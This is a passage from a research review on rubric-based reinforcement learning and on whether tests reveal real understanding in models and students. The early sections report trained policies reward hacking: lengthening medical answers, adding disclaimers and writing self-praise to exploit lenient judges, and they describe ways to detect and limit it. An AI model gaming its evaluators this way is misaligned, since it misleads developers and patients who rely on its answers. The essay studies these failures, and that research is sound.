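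The fall in correctness may not mean that the policy became less reliable sentence by sentence. The judges rated correctness by counting false claims, and the trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long, at about 5,800 characters instead of 2,100. When the policy met more of the criteria that reward content, its answers tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. A patient who reads the longer answer still encounters more errors.

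Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to what the rubrics reward. In the 500 rubrics they analysed, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that an answer can meet by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Another 8.6% went to criteria that require the answer to be correct or to leave something out. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should mention, but an answer can be misleading, bloated or slightly wrong in too many ways to list. Over training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second.

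This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. The researchers did not train a second policy on rubrics with more weight on correctness and compare the two, though they name this as a natural next step. They did repeat the comparison on HealthBench, where 76% of the weight rewards the presence of something. Where both comparisons produced a clear winner, judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy on 68% of prompts, and judges without it preferred the original model on 57%. The overall rating fell by only 0.24. This weaker reversal fits the explanation but does not test it, because only the prompts and the marking had changed, and the policy had still trained on the original rubrics.

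HealthBench scores also rose steadily in the run with the strong judge, even though the judges without a rubric preferred the original answers to the final ones. A benchmark that uses rubrics can reveal that a judge is lenient, but it may miss the faults that rubrics in general leave out.

Another result suggests what the policy had learned. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* reports that the original 7-billion-parameter model met 33% of the medical criteria unaided and 78% with the rubric in its prompt, a much larger gain than any of these training runs achieved. Part of the gain is probably copying, since many criteria state the fact that the answer should contain. But it means that a policy can gain a lot by learning to guess what a rubric will contain, without learning any medicine. In Mahmoud and colleagues' run, safety disclaimers showed the largest gain of any criterion type, from 26%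 to 60%, and a policy can attach a disclaimer to almost any medical answer. Marton and Säljö's students did something similar when they learned to mention each part of a chapter without taking in its content.

### Which weaknesses does a policy find first?

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding a known bias. Its test environment, CHERRL, uses one judge to score the answer against the rubric and another to check for a single irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The reward is the first judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the feature is present. Because the researchers record the two parts separately, they can see when the policy starts to collect the bonus instead of improving its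 answers.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. They counted hacking as having begun once the full reward had diverged from the rubric score and the feature was common among high-scoring answers.

They also measured how the feature related to good work in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. Their odds ratio divides the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A value of 1 means no relationship, and 0.5 means the odds are half as high in successful answers.

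| Feature that earned the bonus | VerInstruct: odds ratio | VerInstruct: hacking began | HealthBench: odds ratio | HealthBench: hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 1.09 | step 116 | 0.91 | step 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | – | never | 1.02 | step 68 |
| A fixed format | 0.86 | step 301 | – | never |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 | 0.57 | step 460 |

Within each set of tasks, the policy found a bias sooner when the feature appeared more often in good answers. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that training reinforces everything in a successful answer, so a harmless habit that good answers often share becomes more common too. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers, so the rubric score discouraged it.

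Even the highest odds ratio was only 1.09, so none of these features was a strong sign of good work. More precisely, the policy quickly found biases that did not conflict with good work. With only six cases, other explanations are possible. A policy cannot earn a bonus for a feature it never writes, and Wang and colleagues suggest that no hacking appeared in two settings because the rewarded feature was rare.

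Within 100 steps of hacking beginning, the share of answers containing each feature rose by at least 40 percentage points for most features. The fixed format spread much more slowly, apparently because the policy had trouble producing it. Even when the researchers asked for it directly, Qwen3-4B managed it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A more capable policy would presumably have exploited it faster.

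Training with a bonus for self-praise did the most damage, lowering the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1. Training without any added bias raised it to 47.4. The early biases are also worrying because they spread while the answers are still improving, so a developer who notices them has little reason to suspect a problem.

### Improving the judge and the rubric

The simplest remedy is to pay for a stronger judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, this cut the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Some of the fall remained, though, and good judges are expensive. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked their training with a judge they trusted, which cost 20 times as much as the one they trained with.

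Developers can also train a model without a judge. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, a frozen copy of the original model is given the rubric, and the model being trained learns to match the copy's predictions of each next word without seeing the rubric itself. This raised medical scores by an average of 6.1 points and science scores by 4.9, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for training with a weak judge. This method removes the judge's mistakes from training but keeps the rubric's omissions, because the rubric guides the copy's predictions.

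The obvious way to address those omissions is to give faults more weight. In the seasons example, an answer that blames distance loses only 0.2, which it can easily regain by mentioning something else. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for training models that answer questions about images, replaces the deduction with a veto, so one confirmed error from a list of pitfalls cancels the credit for everything else. Answer C would then get nothing. A veto is better suited than a deduction to measuring understanding, since a false cause undermines the whole explanation. But it also makes the judge's own errors more damaging, and someone still has to foresee each pitfall.

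With a general criterion, a rubric's writer doesn't have to foresee particular faults. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) has a scale for necessity, on which an answer gets top marks only if removing any part would noticeably weaken it. Rezaei and colleagues had earlier tested general criteria by adding the same list to every rubric, with mixed results. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the trained model's win rate fell from 46.4% to 44.4%, but its win rate corrected for answer length rose from 28.0% to 30.3%.

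The corrected figures also cast doubt on ordinary rubric training. Training with human-written rubrics raised the original model's win rate in these comparisons from 30.0% to 46.4%. With the correction for length, the rate went from 28.2% to 28.0%, which suggests that almost all of the gain on this benchmark came from longer answers.

Rubrics can also fail because they cannot separate good answers from excellent ones. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters so much. In theory, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β controls how closely the policy must stay to the original model, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With β at 0.1, the multiplier for an answer that scores 1.0 is about 148 times the multiplier for one that scores 0.5. The policy's behaviour therefore depends mostly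 on which answers score highest, and a rubric that puts poor answers in the wrong order does little harm.

Zhang and colleagues gave a language model two excellent answers from stronger models, asked it what distinguished them, and turned the differences into new criteria. They repeated this with the best answers under each new version of the rubric. For a patient with serious symptoms, for example, one new criterion required the answer to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained on the refined medical rubrics scored 0.351 on HealthBench, compared with 0.300 when trained on the initial ones.

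The refined rubrics were built to pick the better of two strong answers, but they still did so only 48% of the time, up from 40%, with ties counted as failures. In longer runs, quality held up for much longer than with the initial rubrics but eventually declined too.

### Changing the criteria during training

A fixed rubric gives the policy a fixed target, so Rezaei and colleagues update the rubric during training. At each step, a language model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version, and writes criteria for differences that the rubric does not yet cover. This adds about eight criteria per prompt. The new criteria can catch habits that nobody predicted, such as describing the advice in an answer as "the most relevant", which persuades the judge that it is.

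The best version raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 46.4% to 55.0%, or from 28.0% to 30.4% after correcting for length. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions with known answers, rose from 36.2% to 38.1%. That gain is small, but it is reassuring because the scoring doesn't depend on a judge's taste.

One of the paper's examples shows a risk in this method. A prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards any answer that mentions limewater turning milky. Rezaei and colleagues give "This reaction is specific to CO2" as a desirable addition that the fixed rubric would overlook. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on that sentence would reward a false claim. A model that writes criteria by comparing answers can produce one that rewards a confident but false detail, and the policy will then learn to include that detail.

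Yang and colleagues use a method that takes less work and adds nothing to the rubric. At each training step, they ignore a random 30% to 50% of each prompt's criteria, using the same selection for all answers to that prompt. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion is then rewarded only some of the time, while an answer that is good in many ways loses little reward.

Duplicate criteria weaken this effect. If three criteria all reward clear headings and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which worked better.

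They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and had a stronger judge mark answers to prompts from other benchmarks. In the last third of training, dropping about half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. The score still declined, falling 16.4 points from its peak in science, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Another method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the policy's current answers, did worse in medicine than leaving the rubric unchanged. This may be because the policy is learning to game those criteria.

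### Knowing when to stop

In the same science experiment, the ordinary run reached 67.5 before it declined, while the run with dropout averaged 57.4 in the last third of training. A developer who stopped the ordinary run at its peak would have had a better model than one who used dropout and kept training. But the peak is hard to recognise, because the training judge's score keeps rising after it.

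Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. At each check, they show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each prompt. They then calculate how probable the same policy finds those answers when it cannot see the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

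A token is a word or part of a word. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy's answers without the rubric become more like those it would write if shown the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of the score's own peak. In medical runs with the weak judge and policies of three sizes, stopping when the gap peaked would have given a panel score at most 0.13% below the best.

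This is an easy and useful way to get warning of a weak judge, but it uses the rubric as its standard. Under the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, so a developer who relied on it alone would have had no reason to stop, even though the judges without a rubric still preferred the original model.

Wang and colleagues instead gave a language model the training records and tools for comparing early answers with late ones. Without knowing which bias the researchers had added, it identified when hacking began to within an average of 20 steps across six runs. Monitors that examined the records one step at a time missed the hacking in three of those runs. A habit such as opening with certain words looks suspicious only once it appears in many answers.

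### Rewarding sound steps in mathematics

Results have been more encouraging when rubrics test whether one step follows from another. A program can check the final answer to most competition problems, but a correct answer may come from bad reasoning. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of simplifying 16/64 by crossing out both sixes, which happens to give the right answer, 1/4. The paper uses "miracle step" for a solution that jumps from confused working to the correct result.

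They suspect that the model often remembers the answer. When they made it answer without working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely responses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of flawed reasoning. They acknowledge that this difference is consistent with memorisation but does not prove it.

For each problem, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric that required explicit links between steps and checks on assumptions, and that accepted any valid method. A small model learned to score whole solutions against these rubrics from 0 to 10. The researchers then trained one 4-billion-parameter policy with these scores and another with marks for the final answer alone.

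Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the share of problems with at least one fully sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Harmless errors, which do not affect the final answer, rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this to the longer working, which gives the policy more chances to make mistakes.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged whether the solutions were sound, so the policy might have learned in training to write solutions that Gemini rates highly. Two checks count against this. Its judgments agreed well with those of human experts and showed no bias toward the new policy's solutions. The new policy also got more final answers right on all four sets of test problems, and persuasive writing does not affect that measure.

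Even after training, a further 21% of the AIME problems had correct answers but no sound solution among the 1,024 attempts. But these rubrics tested something closer to understanding than the medical ones did, because the judge had to see that the previous steps justified an item, and mentioning it was not enough. A judge can also check a step of algebra more easily than a claim about a disease.

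### Do the results hold for larger models?

Nearly all these policies had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained ones with 14 and 32 billion parameters under the weak judge in medicine. The larger policies wrote better answers, but the exploitation rate rose by about 25 points at every size, so learning to exploit a weak judge is not limited to very small models. They did not report the comparison with and without the rubric at those larger sizes. A larger model knows more medicine, so the extra claims in its long answers might be true more often.

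Using a larger policy could also make matters worse. These policies learned from judges at least as capable as themselves, but a company training the world's best model has no better model to use as its judge. The slow spread of the fixed format in CHERRL suggests that the policy's lack of skill protected one of the judges.

Large models also sometimes reach correct answers through unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 problems that their small model had solved only through flawed reasoning. The share of each model's correct answers that had faulty reasoning ranged from 4 in 29 for GPT-5 to 12 in 25 for o4-mini. The problems were chosen as likely to elicit flawed reasoning, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

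The studies are also not fully independent. Researchers at Scale AI took part in five of them, and three of those used RubricHub's rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Most of the studies report a single run for each setting. The finding that a policy can exploit a weak judge is secure, because Wang and colleagues reproduced it at another institution with different tasks and judges. The evidence for the reversal between judges with and without a rubric comes mainly from one policy and one collection of rubrics, and a developer whose rubrics put more weight on errors may see a much smaller reversal.

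## Does a model that explains a concept well also know how to use it?

A model that has learned to mention the right facts may still be unable to use them. Physics teachers noticed this problem in their students long before language models existed and built a well-known test to detect it.

### Reciting Newton's third law

The Force Concept Inventory (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) is a multiple-choice test of 29 questions that measures whether students understand force. One question is about a collision between a large truck and a small car. By Newton's third law, each exerts the same force on the other. A student who answers that the truck exerts more force probably believes that greater mass means greater force. A student who answers that neither exerts a force, and that the car simply got in the way, probably believes that obstacles exert no forces.

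The wrong options cover 28 misconceptions of this kind. According to *Evaluating Concept Learning*, teaching material from the University of Maryland, they come from research into students' most common responses. A teacher can therefore often tell from a wrong answer what a student believes. The questions also use everyday language, so students gain little by recognising a technical phrase.

In ordinary physics classes at Arizona high schools, the average score rose from 27% before the course to 48% after it, when guessing among five options would give 20%. At Arizona State University, it rose from 52% to 63%. Hestenes and colleagues treat 80% as the threshold for thinking about force as Newton did. They warn that students with only moderate scores may still get good grades in physics, because ordinary exams tend to leave out qualitative questions in favor of numerical problems that students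 can solve by substituting into an equation.

Swackhamer interviewed 20 students about their choices on the Inventory and found that those who had the relevant concept rarely chose a wrong option, but those without it fairly often chose the right one for a wrong reason. The researchers therefore regard all but the highest scores as an upper limit on what a student understands. They add that students can also memorise the answers, in which case a teacher would need other questions, such as spoken follow-ups.

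Eric Mazur, a physicist at Harvard, read about Halloun and Hestenes's results in 1990 and did not believe they would apply to his own students. When he gave them the test, the results shocked him. Mazur (2007) recalls in *Confessions of a converted lecturer* that one student had asked whether to answer "according to what you taught us" or according to the student's own way of thinking about these things.

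Mazur then put two questions about electric circuits in the same exam. One asked what happens in a simple circuit when a switch closes. The other required students to set up and solve two equations, which most physicists would consider harder. 52% of the students got similar marks on both, 39% did substantially worse on the simple question, and 9% did worse on the calculation. Some got full marks on the calculation and zero on the simple question. Over 40% of the class thought that closing the switch would not change the current through the battery.

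Other students can state a principle but not use it. *Lillian C. McDermott*, an account of research on physics teaching at the University of Washington, reports that people who believed a circuit uses up current could often state that "current is conserved". Hestenes interviewed 16 new graduate students in physics and found that only two really understood why things float. A third of the others could state Archimedes' principle but did not know that the upward force comes from a difference in pressure.

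### Recognising the principle in a new problem

Students can know a principle and still fail to see that a problem requires it. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook problems to eight physics doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Each person sorted the problems by how they would solve them, without solving them.

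The undergraduates grouped problems that looked alike, such as those with blocks on inclined planes, while the doctoral students grouped problems that could be solved with the same law, such as the conservation of energy, even if one involved a spring and another a slope. Both sets of students averaged between eight and nine groups, but the doctoral students took longer, at 45 seconds per problem instead of 30.

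For a second study, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 problems in which the objects did not reliably indicate which law applied. Two of the problems were identical except for the question at the end. One beginner put two problems under conservation of energy because they mentioned energy, although both required conservation of momentum. A professor grouped all but one problem by the underlying law. These results come from one person at each level, so they illustrate the difference but are weak evidence of its size.

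The difference between experts and novices is also one of degree. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre's *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* found that experts relied mostly on principles but did worse when problems looked misleadingly alike, while novices relied mostly on appearance but could use principles.

This suggests two ways to write a transfer task. An examiner can keep the principle and change the objects, or keep the objects and change the question so that it needs a different principle. Someone who judges problems by appearance will tend to fail both. The approach should work for language models too, but examiners know much less about which problems a model treats as similar.

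### When are a few questions enough?

Any exam includes only a few of the possible questions about a concept. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams still work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. A short test can show that someone understands the concept if each of those misunderstandings would lead to at least one wrong answer.

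Suppose people misunderstand the seasons in just two ways. Some think Earth's distance from the Sun causes them, and others think Earth's axis rocks back and forth during the year.

| | Do Australia and Canada have summer together? | Does the axis point the same way all year? | Would an upright axis give strong seasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands | right | right | right |
| Blames distance | wrong | right | wrong |
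| Thinks the axis rocks | right | wrong | right |
| A model with an unusual gap | right | right | wrong |

The first two questions are enough for testing people, since anyone who misunderstands the concept gets one of them wrong. But the model in the last row answers both correctly without understanding the concept. The second and third questions together would have revealed this, but an examiner who knows only about people has no reason to prefer that pair.

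In the paper's notation, X is the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that labels each text valid (1) or invalid (0), and f\* is the correct one. F is the set of interpretations that people hold. A keystone is a minimal set S of texts such that

if f is in F, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A model has **potemkin understanding** if its interpretation agrees with f\* on the whole keystone but differs elsewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades that create an illusion of substance.

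Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams for people are valid for models if models interpret concepts in the same set of ways as people do. It is enough for models to have no misunderstandings that people lack, which is a weaker condition. Even if a model doesn't meet this condition, one that gets 95% on a random sample of questions should get about 95% on others from the same source, but its mark may reveal little about how well it can use the concept in other ways.

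The argument is sound, but its definition of understanding is very strict. A single mistake makes f differ from f\*, so a poet who once miscounted the syllables in a haiku would not count as understanding haiku. People who understand something still make mistakes, so how often a model fails is a more useful measure than whether it ever fails.

### From definition to use

The paper's opening example is about an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first of four lines rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. GPT-4o explained the scheme correctly. It then had to supply the last word of the third line in a poem whose first line ended with "out". "About" would have fitted, but GPT-4o chose "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered no.

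Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers, which seems too strong. The second and fourth lines end with "frost" and "lost", and a person in a hurry might well pick a word that sounds like those. We can't tell from one example whether the mistake is a slip or a lack of understanding.

To measure how common such failures are, the researchers chose 32 concepts, made up of 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it went on to three kinds of task:

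- **Classification:** deciding whether an example is a true instance of the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme.
- **Generation:** producing an instance that meets extra conditions, such as a game in which both players have a strictly dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the other player does).
- **Editing:** changing an example so that it becomes an instance or stops being one, such as filling in the missing part of a haiku.

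The potemkin rate is the share of tasks that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. Because guessing gives the wrong answer half the time in classification, the researchers double the share there, so that a rate of 1 matches guessing. The table gives the original and doubled shares for four of the models and for all seven together.

| Model | Classification, potemkin rate | Classification, wrong | Generation, wrong | Editing, wrong |
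|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

These failures could come from a consistent but mistaken idea of a concept, or from the lack of any consistent idea. To find out which, the researchers had nine models write five true and five false examples of each concept. Each model then classified its own examples in separate sessions. The models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but only 1.5% for o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering.

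A second automated test began with questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. When a model answered one correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them, and wrote a version of each answer with a subtle error. It then graded the answers. The grades differed from the expected ones in 31% of cases, or 0.62 after doubling.

### Are the rates too high?

Doubling the classification error rate is defensible. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, it gets (1 − k)/2 of all the questions wrong, so doubling its error rate gives 1 − k, the share it guessed. But the paper also describes the potemkin rate as the proportion of questions answered incorrectly, and a reader who interprets 0.55 that way will think the models made twice as many errors as they did. The 40% rates for generation and editing are not doubled, so they can be read as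 ordinary error rates.

The doubling is harder to defend in the MMLU test, because Mancoridis and colleagues present 0.62 as a lower bound. They reason that a model that rejects its own answer has misunderstood something, since either the answer or the grade is wrong, and that the test misses any wrong answer the model accepts. That reasoning supports a lower bound of at most 31%, the rate before doubling. Even this may be too high, because a model trying to plant an error might accidentally leave the answer correct and then rightly accept it, which the test would count as a failure to understand the concept. The MMLU test gave o3-mini a rate of 0.66, although that model almost never contradicted itself about its own examples in the other test, so the two tests probably measure different things.

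Some of the benchmark tasks also required much more than knowing the concept. An outcome of a game is Pareto optimal if no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. To show they could use this idea, models had to fill a three-by-three table with payoffs that produced a specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory for the concepts they had defined correctly. Many economics students who understand Pareto optimality would need scratch paper and several attempts to fill in such a table.

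In other tasks the correct answer was debatable. Models had to judge whether 40 Reddit posts, by people asking if they were overreacting, showed particular psychological biases. The majority view of three psychologists counted as the correct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with the majority 31% of the time. Yet when it wrote examples of the same biases, or edited posts to add or remove them, the experts accepted all its work. It probably understood the biases, and many of the posts were probably unclear.

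Mancoridis and colleagues considered the objection that one definition is too little evidence of understanding, since a teacher would also want to see a student apply the idea a few times. They found that also requiring some correct classifications improved the results only modestly. But they then counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten more questions correctly. A model that gets 95% of such questions right would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

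The paper's biggest gap is that no people took the benchmark. The researchers reply that the models made mistakes that people who understood the concepts would not make, and they give examples. But they chose those examples to illustrate such mistakes, so the examples cannot show how often people would fail the same tasks. In a similar dispute about reading comprehension, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) argues that an earlier claim overestimated people and underestimated models.

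### People who can define what they cannot use

The physics research provides some of the missing comparison. According to Mazur, all students can recite Newton's third law after a couple of months of teaching, but many still think that the truck pushes harder than the car. GPT-4o's failure with its rhyme shows the same kind of gap as the people who said that current is conserved but reasoned as though a circuit used it up, and the many trainee teachers who knew that Earth is tilted but could not use the tilt to explain the seasons. At least in physics, then, a correct definition doesn't show that a person can use the concept either, and a model that can define a concept but not use it is failing in a way that people also do.

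This undermines the choice of definitions as the keystone, but not the formal argument. The Inventory also supports the claim that human misunderstandings are few and predictable. Swackhamer found that the students' explanations sounded "as if the students were reciting the results of previous interviews". Because misunderstandings are so predictable, 29 questions can reveal a lot about a student. A test for models would need similar research into how models go wrong, and that research would need updating as the models changed.

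People and models both have this gap, but its size may also differ between them. Mazur's figures and the potemkin rates come from different subjects and tasks, so we cannot compare them to find which gap is larger. Researchers could settle this by testing students on the same 32 concepts and, for each concept, analysing only the students who defined it correctly.

### Newer models and unfamiliar problems

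All the models in the potemkin study are now old. In mid-2025, *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4 still ranked 9.11 above 9.9, and argued that models can explain principles perfectly without being able to apply them reliably. Later tests suggest that the gap between explaining and applying has narrowed a great deal for textbook concepts in written questions, but they differ too much from the potemkin benchmark to show by how much.

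The Force Concept Inventory is no longer a good test of whether a model can use the concepts it explains, since its questions and answers have been online for years and models have probably trained on them. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) used a similar but still unpublished test of 21 questions on relative motion. Each of three models answered every question 30 times. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, compared with 62% for 267 first-year physics students. With its reasoning mode on, GPT-5.2 reached about 85%.

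All three models got 11 of the questions right nearly every time. Most of their mistakes came from misreading the drawings, which suggests that they knew the physics but not what they were looking at. On one question about combining velocities, GPT-5.2 was wrong in all 30 attempts, while about 84% of students were right. (The researchers inferred the type of mistake from the models' written reasoning, which may not describe how a model reached its answer.)

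Tufino and colleagues also found that a model's wrong answers usually fell on the same option, while students' wrong answers were more spread out. They see this as a structural difference between models and students. The way they were compared may explain part of the difference, because 30 answers from one model are more like one student taking the test 30 times than like 30 different students. A fairer comparison would use many models, or ask each student the same question repeatedly.

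In one of their questions, a single word misled GPT-5.2. The English translation used "comoving", which physicists associate with relativity, although the question had nothing to do with relativity. The model chose a wrong answer 97% of the time, but when the researchers changed the word to "attached", it was right 80% of the time. Similarly, the beginner in Chi's study saw the word "energy" and chose the wrong law. Changing the wording while keeping the physics the same would also be useful in a transfer task.

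Relative motion is standard textbook material, so this test presented familiar physics in an unfamiliar form. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) changed the physics itself. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to work out the laws of three worlds, make predictions and review their conclusions. In the easiest world, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. The second follows Aristotle's mechanics, and the hardest, Decay World, differs from real physics in four areas at once.

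Decay World gives the most useful result, because models may have read about the other two. Aristotle's mechanics is in many books, and the belief that velocity is proportional to force is one of the Inventory's 28 misconceptions. In Decay World, the models struggled mainly with calculations that combined several areas of physics, and getting the direction of an effect right did not ensure that they got the amount right. Mazur's students had the opposite problem, since they could calculate but could not say what would happen when a switch closed. The models also claimed too much in more than two-thirds of their reviews, so their own judgments of whether they had understood a new world were unreliable.

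Other results show large gains with some remaining weaknesses. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) found that recent models nearly reached the maximum score on its quantum mechanics questions and improved greatly in classical mechanics, but still had trouble with spatial problems in electromagnetism. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) tested models on 100 common-sense puzzles, such as whether to walk or drive a rental car to the return lot. GPT-4o scored 39.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.3%. Even the best models had consistency scores 6 to 16 percentage points below their accuracy, because they sometimes got the same puzzle right in one attempt and wrong in another. One correct answer is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, so an examiner should ask a model the same question several times.

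A model can also use a concept better than it can explain it. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested models' grammar by checking whether they gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, and by asking them to judge the sentences. Models often did better on the first test, much as native speakers can use a rule they cannot state. Among the Gemma 3 models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, the difference in the best-resourced languages fell from 47 percentage points in the smallest model to 7 in the largest. Part of the difference arose because such models have had little practice at answering questions. An examiner who judged the smallest model only by its answers would have greatly underestimated how much grammar it could use.

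## What does live questioning reveal that a written answer does not?

In an oral examination, the examiner can base each question on the last answer and immediately ask about anything it left unclear, whereas the examiner who sets a written paper has to choose every question before seeing any answers.

Suppose Tom has now memorised the answers to the teacher's two follow-up questions about the seasons. The teacher asks him aloud why there are seasons. Tom replies that Earth's axis leans by 23.5°, so in June the northern half leans toward the Sun and gets steeper sunlight and longer days. The teacher asks what is different in December. Tom says that the northern half now leans away from the Sun, which is also correct and close to what a textbook would say. But he could say this whether he thinks the axis keeps pointing the same way while Earth travels round to the other side of the Sun or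 thinks the axis rocks back and forth. So the teacher asks whether the axis has moved since June, and Tom says that it has tipped back.

A written paper could have included that third question, but the teacher would have had to think of it beforehand, and a coach might have thought of it too. If each answer can lead to any of five follow-ups, a three-question examination draws on 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 possible questions, and a fourth question makes it 156. A pupil who relies on memory has to prepare for all of them, while Asha can work out each answer from the same mechanism. In practice the number is smaller, because pupils misunderstand the seasons in only a few ways and examiners tend to ask about those.

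The choice of follow-up questions matters as much as their number. In the coached class from the earlier calculation, a pupil who got full marks and also knew Australia's season in December had an 85% chance of understanding. A second unrehearsed question would raise this to 96% if it distinguished pupils who understood from those who didn't as well as the first, and independently of it. Asking about New Zealand would hardly raise it, since anyone who was right about Australia would also be right about New Zealand.

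### What human examiners cost, and how far they agree

Oral examinations take a lot of staff time. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) cites a course in which examining 40 students took 20 hours of the final examination week. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites a larger course in which 21 staff gave each of 628 students two five-minute examinations, which took about 180 hours, or 17 minutes per student. At $25 an hour, the examinations cost about $12.50 per student in the first course and $7 in the second.

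Examiners also differ in how strict they are. Challen and Zilles cite research on a British clinical examination for doctors in which the examiner's leniency alone changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. At five medical schools, pairs of examiners who watched the same performance often disagreed about it. Written work has the same problem. In another study they cite, 28 markers using a shared rubric showed almost no agreement about programming assignments.

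Examiners agree more when they follow a shared rubric and fixed criteria, and some also read their questions from a script. Challen and Zilles point out that this gives up much of the flexibility that made the format attractive. An examiner who had to ask everyone the same three questions would in one sense be fairer to Tom's classmates, but might never ask Tom about the axis.

### Examinations by voice agent

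Students in a course on managing AI products at New York University's business school submitted thoughtful project analyses, but many could not explain a single decision when their teachers questioned them in class. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) describe replacing the final exam with an oral exam run by AI, which 36 students took in December 2025 and 37 took the following spring.

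One voice agent asked about the student's own project, including the choice of data and what could go wrong, and another discussed a business case from the course. The conversations averaged 22 minutes in the first group and 30 in the second. Three language models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-5) each marked every transcript from 0 to 4 on five qualities, read one another's marks and reasons, and revised their own. Claude then combined the results into a grade.

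Ipeirotis and Rizakos measured agreement between the models with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. After the models read one another's work, alpha rose from 0.52 to 0.86 in the first group and from 0.65 to 0.90 in the second. Researchers conventionally regard 0.80 as good. But people who have compared notes also agree more, whether or not they are right. Ipeirotis and Rizakos think the models really were persuaded, because the models cited the transcript when they changed a mark. This is weak evidence, since the instructions required them to cite it. The initial figures are a better guide to how consistently different models mark an oral examination.

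The comparison with human marks was informal. The instructor and a teaching assistant graded all 36 examinations in the first group, and the instructor's marks were closest to those of Gemini, the most lenient model. After reading the evidence from the stricter models, the instructor accepted most of their deductions. That evidence may have been good, but the instructor's agreement was not an independent check on the models because it came after reading their evidence.

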